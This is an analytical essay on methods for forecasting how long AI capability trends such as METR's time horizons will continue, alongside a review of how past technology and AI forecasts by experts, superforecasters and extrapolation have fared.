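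## Putting probabilities on an unknown stopping point

The data on AI capabilities don't yet show a ceiling, and METR's evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up doesn't show how long the faster pace will last. Some forecasting methods can still produce probabilities when the ceiling is unknown. They use the trend's age, its past fluctuations, a set of candidate curves or expert opinion, and each method relies on an assumption that early data cannot confirm.

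### Lindy's law and Gott's rule

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander recommends Lindy's law as the default for anyone who doesn't trust detailed models of AI progress. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gave the law a precise form. If a process has lasted T years, the chance that it will end within the next x years is

P(remaining life < x) = x/(T + x).

Gott assumes that an observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in a process's life. A process that has lasted T years will end within the next x years only if more than T/(T + x) of its life has already passed, and the probability of that is x/(T + x).

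Caves reports in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* that Gott thought of the rule at the Berlin Wall. The Wall was then eight years old, and Gott gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years, which is one-third to three times its age. It came down 20 years later.

Alexander dates the era of scaling up AI models from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, and the median remaining life is seven years. The mean is infinite because the chance of surviving another x years falls too slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/x.

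Alexander states the law loosely, saying that a process will continue "on average" for as long as it already has. The forecast changes if "average" means the mean. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives the distribution of lifetimes for which mean remaining life is proportional to age. If mean remaining life equals the current age, T, the chance of surviving another x years is (T/(T + x))². A seven-year-old trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years and a median remaining life of 2.9 years.

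The choice of starting date matters even more. Alexander measures a trend's age from the last time it changed shape, and growth in AI capabilities seems to have sped up around 2024.

| Start of the trend | Age | Median remaining life | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, which Alexander dates to 2017 | 9 years | 9 years | 18% |
| Start of the scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 7 years | 22% |
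| Faster growth since 2024 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 44% |
| Anthropic's speed-up since October 2025 | 1 year | 1 year | 67% |

These rows are consistent because they are about the ends of different things. Either a return to the slower pace of 2019 to 2023 or a further acceleration would end the trend in the third row but not the one in the second. Acceleration counts as an end because the rule gives a date for the next change but not its direction.

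### When the age of a trend is informative

*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) argues that both usual derivations of Gott's rule are wrong. If someone picks a process at random without knowing its age, there is a 50% chance that it is in the first half of its life. Once they know the age, the forecast depends on what they believed about lifetimes beforehand. The correct procedure is to rule out every lifetime shorter than the present age and rescale the probabilities of the rest. This gives Gott's formula only if the prior probability of a total lifetime L is proportional to 1/L², a distribution with no typical lifetime.

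Caves illustrated this with a list he made in 1999 of 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department. Under Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six dogs older than ten that it would not live that long, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying that the rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the list. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

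He concludes that the rule is the best available guess when a process has no identifiable time scale. But AI does have some, because training runs use a growing share of the world's chips, and OpenAI's data centre capacity cannot keep growing at its recent pace much beyond 2030. Gott's rule does not account for these limits and gives a seven-year-old trend a 19% chance of lasting another 30 years. Doubling every four months for that long would multiply time horizons by about 10²⁷.

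Even a generous upper limit on how long a trend can last can change the near-term forecast considerably. If a forecaster is sure that the present pace cannot last more than ten more years, they can rule out longer durations and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. This raises the chance that the pace ends within two years from 22% to 38%, and cuts the median remaining time from seven years to just under three.

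Sandberg and colleagues would cautiously apply Gott's reasoning to the date of a sigmoid's inflection point if the starting date is known, but not to the curve's level, which is rarely near the halfway mark. Applied to time, the rule gives a median of seven more years until the inflection point, or 21 doublings at the current pace. But applying it to a 12-hour horizon gives a median ceiling of 24 hours, which would put a logistic curve at its inflection point today.

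### Random walks with drift

Gott's rule uses only the age of a trend, whereas Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, also use its past fluctuations. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which changes each year by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year shifts the whole future path, with no tendency to return to the old trend line.

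The forecast extends the average change of the past m years from today's value. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the variance of the error τ years ahead is

K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second comes from error in the estimated drift, which matters more the further ahead one forecasts. The two terms are equal when τ = m.

METR's series covers about seven years, so m = 7. Suppose time horizons grow by three doublings a year and K equals one doubling.

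| Years ahead | Variance from future shocks | Variance from the estimated drift | Total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 2.1 doublings |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 3.7 doublings |

Seven changes are also too few to estimate K well. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by multiplying the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 1.5 here, and by using a distribution with wider tails than a normal distribution. The central forecast is then 9 doublings after three years, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 14, and 21 doublings after seven years, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 30.

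These intervals may still be too narrow, because the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's sample that improved faster also tended to have larger shocks. For something improving as fast as AI time horizons, their two fitted relationships would give K as 1.2 or 2.3 doublings a year. Both estimates extrapolate well beyond DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample.

Farmer and Lafond backtested the method on 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and solar panels. They made 6,391 forecasts from past years, each looking up to 20 years ahead and using only the six most recent years of data available at the time. Errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice the predicted size. The formula matched the results after they allowed shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated. In the AI example, that correction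 widens the intervals by roughly a quarter to a third.

In the backtest, errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond used longer histories, up to the 16 years they tested in detail. This favours starting the trend in 2019 rather than 2024, unless AI changes pace more abruptly than most technologies.

Part of the method's success may come from the choice of technologies. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over the whole period. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Even with those removed, progress at long range was slightly slower than predicted, although the difference was not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead.

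A random walk has no ceiling, which is its main weakness for a forecaster worried about one. In this model, a permanent halt is an unusually long run of bad shocks, no more likely than an equally long run of good ones.

### Damped trends

A forecaster who expects growth to fade can build the fading into the extrapolation. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, multiply the trend by a damping factor φ at every step, so that the forecast h steps ahead is

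S + b(φ + φ² + … + φʰ),

where S is the current level and b is the current change per step. If φ is 1, the trend continues unchanged. If φ is between 0 and 1, the forecast levels off at S + bφ/(1 − φ). The table applies this to the logarithm of an AI time horizon that is growing by three doublings a year.

| φ per year | Doublings after 3 years | Doublings after 7 years | Doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
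| 1 | 9 | 21 | no limit |
| 0.9 | 7.3 | 14.1 | 27 |
| 0.8 | 5.9 | 9.5 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3 |

Applied to logarithms, the method produces a Gompertz curve from today onwards. With φ = 0.8, a horizon that is 12 hours today would level off at about 25 working years.

A damped trend can also represent sudden stops. Suppose growth continues at full speed but has a 10% chance of ending for good each year. Expected growth is then 0.9 times the old rate in the first year, 0.81 times in the second, and so on, which is exactly the damped forecast for φ = 0.9. *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (Gardner, 2015) gives a related interpretation, in which a trend runs for an average of φ/(1 − φ) periods before it changes slope, or nine periods for φ = 0.9.

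This lets us compare damping with Gott's rule. A constant 10% annual risk gives a 19% chance that the trend ends within two years, close to Gott's 22%, but only a 4% chance that it lasts another 30 years, compared with Gott's 19%. Someone planning for 2028 can therefore use either assumption, but the choice matters a great deal for 2050.

Gardner and McKenzie tested damping on 1,001 business, economic and demographic series from a forecasting competition run by Spyros Makridakis. The mean error was 16.2% with damping and 18.1% with an undamped straight line. Damping's advantage grew from 0.4 percentage points one step ahead to 3.1 points 18 steps ahead. In a later test on 3,003 series, the fitting procedure damped the trend to some degree in 84%. Gardner calls damping the most accurate way to extrapolate on average, though he acknowledges that another method, Theta, beat it in the competition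 that supplied the 3,003 series.

This record is better evidence for caution about trends in general than for damping in AI forecasts. In a subset of 111 of the original series, most of the yearly ones had strong trends. The procedure damped only about a fifth of them, and the overall gain in accuracy was negligible. Gardner also warns that the method may forecast too little growth when a trend is strong. The tests compared damping with straight lines on an ordinary scale, not with exponentials.

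METR's series has a strong trend that has recently steepened, so a fitting procedure would probably set the damping parameter φ at or near 1, which leaves the trend undamped or nearly so. A forecaster who wants damping has to choose φ using information from outside the series, such as expected limits on chips and power.

### Weighting several curves

A forecaster can give each plausible curve shape a probability and combine the resulting forecasts, instead of choosing one curve. For example, they could weight the three made-up curves compared earlier, which all start from a 16-hour horizon: an exponential that doubles every four months, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 500 hours, and a superexponential.

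| Curve | Probability | Horizon in two years | Horizon in five years | Time to a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 60% | 1,024 hours | 520,000 hours | 28 months |
| Logistic | 30% | 340 hours | 500 hours | never |
| Superexponential | 10% | about 4,700 hours | about 4 trillion hours | 21 months |

The probability-weighted average horizon in two years is about 1,200 hours, and the superexponential curve accounts for almost 40% of it. In five years the average is over 400 billion hours, practically all of it from that curve, which has a 10% weight. Halving that weight would halve the five-year average but leave the median at 520,000 hours.

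For dates, the logistic curve has the largest effect instead. There is a 70% chance of reaching a working year within 28 months and a 30% chance of never reaching it, so there is no average date. Cutting the logistic curve's weight to 10% would still leave the 95th percentile at "never". As with Moss's S-curve, the data can't determine that weight.

Different ways of averaging growth curves can give different dates for reaching a threshold, even when every curve reaches it. Suppose the threshold is 12 doublings away and the doubling time is equally likely to be four or eight months. The curves reach the threshold in four and eight years, so the average time is six years. But the average of their levels reaches it after only four years and four months, because the fast curve is by then at twice the threshold. Averaging the logarithms of the levels gives five years and four months.

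The fastest curve has the most influence on an average of forecast capability levels, while averaging the dates at which curves reach a threshold gives more weight to the slowest. Farmer and Lafond avoid the problem by forecasting the median cost, since uncertainty about the drift makes the mean grow without limit at long range. For AI, it is safer to report the probability of reaching a threshold by each date, including the probability of never reaching it. Those probabilities can be averaged across curves without one extreme value dominating the average.

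Combined forecasts have a good record in other fields. Petropoulos and colleagues report that the best entries in the M4 forecasting competition combined several methods, and that combining helps more when the methods' errors are not highly correlated. Combining methods that make similar errors therefore adds little. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production (Wright's law). The two forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

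Three curves fitted to METR's time horizons share any error in those horizons. Adding a forecast based on chips, power and spending would be more useful than adding a fourth curve, because many of that forecast's errors have different causes.

### Expert panels and judgement

Experts can consider things that no curve includes, such as a promising method still in the laboratory. Surveys combine their answers into a distribution of dates, usually summarised by the median. Sarma and colleagues discuss a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, published in 2025. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires companies to deploy the technology, but the 69-year gap suggests that the wording matters too. According to Sarma and colleagues, framing the same milestone differently can shift the answers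 by 10 to 15 years.

The answers also change substantially between surveys. The median of 2047 was 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before, and the date for full automation had moved 48 years earlier. A shift of that size suggests that the earlier intervals gave too little weight to early dates, even though experts should change their minds when the evidence changes. No one can check the panels' calibration directly, because too few forecasts in the field have known outcomes.

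Farmer and Lafond list reasons why experts may err together, including shared information, herding and vested interests. They still recommend using expert judgement alongside statistical forecasts, since each can expose mistakes in the other.

Forecasters can also use judgement to adjust a statistical forecast. Gardner discusses a checklist by Armstrong, Green and Graefe that advises damping a trend towards zero, or averaging it with similar series, when the forecast period is longer than the period covered by the data. By that rule, anyone extending METR's seven-year series beyond 2033 should assume much slower growth. Gardner considers the rule too cautious because he often has strong reasons to expect growth over periods longer than the relevant history.

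Such adjustments are easiest to evaluate if forecasters publish the unadjusted figure and the reason for the change. If a forecaster predicts slower growth because chips will run short by 2030, readers can later check whether the shortage happened, which they can't do if the reason was a general feeling that the line looks too steep.

### Which observation would separate the curves soonest

The table shows how the probabilities in the three-curve example should change if one new result falls exactly on the exponential. METR's usual error bars correspond to a standard deviation of half a doubling.

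| Date of the result | Exponential | Logistic | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new result | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| In 12 months | 67% | 28% | 5% |
| In 18 months | 86% | 14% | under 1% |
| In 24 months | over 99% | under 1% | under 1% |

The last row is too optimistic because models also scatter around their trend for reasons other than measurement error. If the total standard deviation were one doubling, the logistic curve would still have a 12% probability after a result in 24 months.

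The result would also be evidence against only this ceiling. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 5,000 hours would have reached about 850 hours by then, compared with 1,024 on the exponential, so the same result would hardly change its probability. Continued growth rules out low ceilings one by one, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling. Under Gott's rule, continued growth also changes the forecast only slightly. One more year would raise the median remaining life of a seven-year-old trend from seven years to eight and lower the chance that it ends within two years from 22% to 20%.

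Growth over a full year is more informative than one model's position. During the second year, the exponential curve gains three doublings, the logistic 1.7 and the superexponential 4.5. With four models at the start of that year and four at the end, and independent errors of half a doubling each, the 95% interval for the gain would be about ±0.7 doublings, which is narrow enough to tell the three curves apart. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount would not affect the measured gain.

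Investment could give an earlier warning of a slowdown caused by a shortage of compute. Data centres take so long to build that a sharp fall in new construction would be visible before it affected the training of new models. Investment would not help predict a ceiling caused by a lack of ideas or data.

### How far one new model should move a forecast

Suppose a new model's horizon is twice as long as the trend predicted. If the prediction and the measurement are equally uncertain, the best estimate is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, or half a doubling above the original trend line. At four months per doubling, that moves the forecast date for every threshold two months earlier.

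The growth rate should also change slightly. In Farmer and Lafond's method, the drift is the total change over the period divided by its length. Half an extra doubling raises three doublings a year to 3.07 with seven years of data, and to 3.2 with two and a half years. A task length of one working year is 7.4 doublings above a 12-hour horizon, or just under 30 months away at the old pace. After the surprise, it is 27 months away with the longer history and 26 with the shorter one. A single model with twice the expected horizon should therefore bring this threshold forward by three or four months.

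The adjustment should be smaller if the measurement is unusually uncertain, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, or if the model attracted attention because it set a record, since records tend to include lucky measurements. It should be larger if several models from different companies beat the trend, or if an independent measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index shows the same jump.

Good forecasts shouldn't keep moving in a direction that the forecaster could have predicted. Someone who expects the next model to make their predicted date earlier should move the date now, by the amount they expect. Repeated revisions towards earlier dates, like those in the surveys of researchers, suggest that forecasters reacted too little to earlier results, although a few surprises in the same direction can also be chance.

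Deciding on the response in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set explicit triggers for reassessing their plans. For example, officials would revise the assumptions behind longer timelines once AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own, or once it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

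## How past extrapolations turned out

In some well-known failures, forecasters expected a slowdown too early, and in others they extended the trend too far. These cases show what can go wrong with either choice. But they are famous because the forecasts failed so badly, so counting them doesn't show how often each mistake happens.

### Slowdowns that came later than expected

Astral Codex Ten ranks solar power forecasts second in its mock hall of fame, behind the failed sigmoid fit to METR's data. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency (IEA) published an outlook that projected 244 gigawatts in 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. The outlook implied growth of 12% a year, but capacity had grown by about 40% a year over the previous decade and continued at roughly that pace until 2016.

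The IEA's baseline scenario describes what would happen if governments kept their existing policies, and the agency doesn't present any of its scenarios as predictions. Many governments instead increased their support for solar. This reasonably excuses one missed figure, but it is a weaker excuse for the later editions, in which the IEA kept projecting that yearly installations would level off.

The simple trend eventually proved wrong too, but by much less. Growth of 40% a year from 2009 would have produced about 3,600 gigawatts by 2024, roughly twice the actual total, while growth of 12% a year would have produced about 125 gigawatts, a fifteenth of the actual total.

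The United Nations intends its medium projection of birth rates as a prediction. Its 2012 revision projected that South Korea's fertility would recover slowly from about 1.3 children per woman, but it fell to 0.72 in 2023 before edging up to 0.75 in 2024. The UN has also had successes. In 1958 it projected a world population of about 6.3 billion for the year 2000, and the actual number was 6.1 billion.

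In a 1956 paper on oil, the geophysicist M. King Hubbert made one accurate forecast and one that was far too low. Both depended on estimates of how much oil was recoverable, from which he drew production curves that would use it up. He predicted that United States production would peak between 1965 and 1970, and it did peak in 1970. He predicted that world production would peak at about 12.5 billion barrels a year around 2000, but production that year was about 27 billion barrels and still rising. The American forecast held until 2018, when shale drilling took output past its 1970 level.

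Forecasts of Covid-19 failed much faster. In April 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation fitted an S-shaped curve to cumulative deaths and predicted about 60,000 American deaths by August 4. The upper end of its interval was about 127,000, but the actual number was about 156,000. The institute meant this as a prediction, on the condition that social distancing continued. Many states relaxed their rules in May, which accounts for part of the error. Another part came from using a curve that had to flatten soon after daily deaths peaked.

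### Trends that stopped early

A forecast for nuclear power was wrong by a similar amount in the opposite direction. In 1974, the International Atomic Energy Agency forecast 3,600 to 5,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity for the year 2000. Actual capacity that year was about 350 gigawatts. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected after the oil crisis, construction costs rose, and public opposition increased. None of these causes was visible in the growth curve for reactors.

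In 1996, Intel's chief executive, Andrew Grove, predicted that a processor in 2011 would have a billion transistors and run at 10 gigahertz. Intel's mainstream processors of 2011 had about a billion transistors but ran at less than 4 gigahertz. Both quantities had grown steadily for decades, so no one could have told from the length and smoothness of the two trends which would last.

The population equation of 1960 is a third example of a failed extrapolation. Anyone who wanted to discredit trend extrapolation could collect many such cases, just as Alexander collected cases where people predicted too early that growth would level off.

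### Energy forecasts scored as a group

A fairer test is to score a whole set of forecasts, not just the famous ones. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) did this for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They compared actual costs in 2019 with experts' predictions, which earlier researchers had collected, and with forecasts they generated from simple models using data up to various past years. Some models assumed that costs fall at a constant rate over time, and others that they fall as deployment grows.

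The models' median forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges contained those costs more often. Experts generally gave narrower ranges. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier reviews found the same overconfidence, with outcomes falling outside experts' ranges too often.

But even the models underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Verdolini and her co-authors think this was probably because policies and markets changed the whole energy sector. The six technologies therefore provide fewer than six independent tests. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary of the study by the research centre CMCC, co-author Laura Diaz Anadon also warns that the study covers one period and a set of correlated technologies.

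Social pressure may explain part of the experts' caution. In Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir says that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though solar has already had such a fall. He also warns that prices could hit a floor, and solar prices rose in early 2021 when polysilicon became expensive.

Experts seem more useful when they describe a technology's characteristics than when they predict its future cost. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much customisation they needed, then used cost data from similar technologies to turn the answers into forecasts. For solar and wind power, the forecast ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. This approach could help when a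 technology is too new to have a trend.

### The MATH and MMLU tournament

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley offered prizes for predicting the best AI scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions at levels from high school to professional. Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*. For June 2022, forecasters had expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the best AI scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both far out in the tails of the forecasts.

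Progress was also somewhat faster than predicted on a video recognition test. It was slower than predicted on the fourth benchmark, which measured whether a model could still recognise images altered to fool it.

The forecasting website limited how wide some predictions could be, which probably made the misses look worse. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, to predict 2026 MATH scores without that limit. The 2022 score of 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

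But the size of the MATH error also depended on luck. Google's Minerva, which scored 50.3%, came out on the day the question closed, and the previous record was about 7%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Because scores rose so abruptly, a forecaster could be far off on the June 2022 score even after predicting the date of the jump almost correctly.

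Some forecasters did better in the second year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared his published forecasts with the results. The MATH score of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU score fell at the 66th. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than him, but the professional forecasters he had originally hired missed badly on MMLU again. Steinhardt had predicted many of the causes of progress, such as larger models, but he had forgotten that developers would also train them on more data.

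### The tournament of 2022

A larger group answered overlapping questions in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts of 169 experts and superforecasters (generalists with an outstanding record of predicting world events). By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The table gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the results AI went on to achieve.

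| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results depended on language models improving faster than expected, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The same participants overestimated progress in green technology, so pessimism about technology in general can't explain their low AI forecasts. Their median forecasts for the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity in 2024 were $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

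Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Such questions favour simple rules, so the result only modestly supports extrapolating something that grows as quickly as AI's time horizons.

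### Monthly forecasts since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, which it plans to continue for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions, and panellists explain their reasoning in writing.

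Several early forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel already look too low. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. The forecast was much too low, but solving two or three more problems changes the score a lot on a test that small.

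In April and May 2026, the panel also predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median predictions of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' median implied a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's long-run trend. Doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours.

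For artificial general intelligence (AGI), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it existed. Conditional on that agreement, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The definition required a system that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. Because the question depended on the panel's agreement, forecasters had to predict the panel's future opinion as well as the technology. The institute had already revised its *Introducing LEAP* after the blogger titotal pointed out an error in how it presented another question of this kind.

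Todd (2026), who was a member of the panel, reviews its forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He forecast that AI models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030, which was higher than most forecasts. The models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

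The largest forecasting error Todd reports comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median forecast was that an AI would solve a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. The forecast looks badly wrong, but mathematicians haven't yet validated the proof, and doing so could take years.

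### Forecasts of AI that were too fast

The errors of people who already expect rapid progress have been more balanced between overestimates and underestimates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers. Half the respondents expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. The table compares the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

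| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
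| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high partly because some forecasters relied on an S-curve. They argued that scores usually rise quickly to the maximum once they reach the steep middle of the curve, but this time the scores stopped short. Many of those who forecast revenue extrapolated from earlier growth of two- to threefold a year, but revenue grew 4.8-fold, even after an outdated starting figure was corrected.

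*AI 2027* also predicted fast progress in coding, with AI agents scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025. The record was only 80.9% at the end of the year. When the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in February 2026, it estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was very roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, events that take a year in the scenario would take about 18 months. Todd cites a later estimate of 70% to 90%.

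Other parts of the scenario were too slow. It put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. The speed-up from AI that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's November assessment was also ahead of the scenario's schedule. A single grade for the pace of *AI 2027* therefore averages errors in opposite directions. The authors also graded their own work. The scenario was their most likely single path, which was faster than their median forecasts.

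Forecasters who expected unusually fast progress in 2025 were also wrong. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) says that such progress had seemed quite plausible beforehand. When it didn't happen, the author lowered their probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. METR's later evidence of acceleration at Anthropic suggests that the author may have lowered it too much.

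Todd finds that leaders of AI companies were the main group to predict faster progress than occurred, though not by much. Things they expected in six months usually took between six and 18 months. Earlier AI researchers did far worse. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but none beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Simon and Newell were not extending a measured trend, so their error is evidence against confident intuition rather than against extrapolation.

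METR's 2025 extrapolation underestimated the pace of progress. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon about four times as long as it implied. One of the study's main authors still thinks it did well at estimating the long-run slope and at extrapolating to a one-month horizon in 2030. But progress would now have to slow considerably for models to reach that horizon as late as 2030.

A less formal prediction has held up better. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people who extend lines on graphs had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that by July 2026 several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on this benchmark, though not clearly ahead of them.

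### Exponential growth bias

People tend to underestimate exponential growth when they extrapolate by intuition. In a 1975 study, *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years and asked what it would be five years later. The index grows about 2.7-fold a year, so the answer is roughly 22,000. Adding the latest yearly increase five times gives only 613.

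It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the right answer. The errors were larger when growth was faster. Graphs, instructions about exponential growth and everyday experience with growing quantities didn't remove them. Participants' answers curved upwards, but their growth rate was too low, and participants only partly offset this by shifting the whole curve up.

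A fitted exponential doesn't have this bias, which is one reason a simple formula can beat an expert. Todd describes a related mistake in his own forecasts. He hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20% when a score is growing exponentially.

The bias doesn't explain every low forecast. The LEAP experts' median for METR's time horizons fits steady exponential growth, but at the slower pace from before 2024. Todd attributes many of his early errors to uncertainty about which pace would hold. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster growth since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a figure between the two trends. That was a reasonable compromise at the time, even though the faster trend continued.

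### How far ahead extrapolation works

No study covered here finds a forecast horizon at which simple extrapolation stops beating the alternatives. In the 2022 tournament, it beat individual forecasters on questions that resolved within about three years. In a Metaculus tournament on AI, forecasts only narrowly beat chance. A review of that tournament published by Open Philanthropy found no strong evidence that forecasts were less accurate at about two years than at less than one. In Farmer and Lafond's backtest, errors grew steadily with the forecast horizon, but the test didn't compare extrapolation with human experts.

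The failures over longer periods suggest that a forecaster needs specific knowledge to beat trend extrapolation. Someone who understood chip voltages could have beaten the clock-speed extrapolation, and someone who foresaw the cost of reactors could have beaten the nuclear one. A general belief that growth must slow would have helped in both cases, but it would have produced a bad forecast for solar.

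The number of years over which a trend can safely be extrapolated may vary by technology. When solar capacity was growing by 40% a year, it doubled about every two years. An AI time horizon that doubles every four months grows as much in two years as solar capacity did in about 12. If errors depend more on how far a quantity has grown than on how much time has passed, a two-year AI forecast is already long-range. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies tend to have larger shocks, which gives this idea some support.

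Too few long-range AI forecasts have known outcomes to show how far trend extrapolation can be trusted. Sarma and colleagues also note this shortage. Conditional forecasts are even harder to score. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up if models achieved certain results. Most of those predictions can't be judged right or wrong unless models achieve those results.

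Forecasters' short-term accuracy hasn't helped to identify who is right about the long term. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' scores had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of human extinction. In the survey for 2025, people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The tournament's next group of questions will be scored in 2030. In one of them, experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists.
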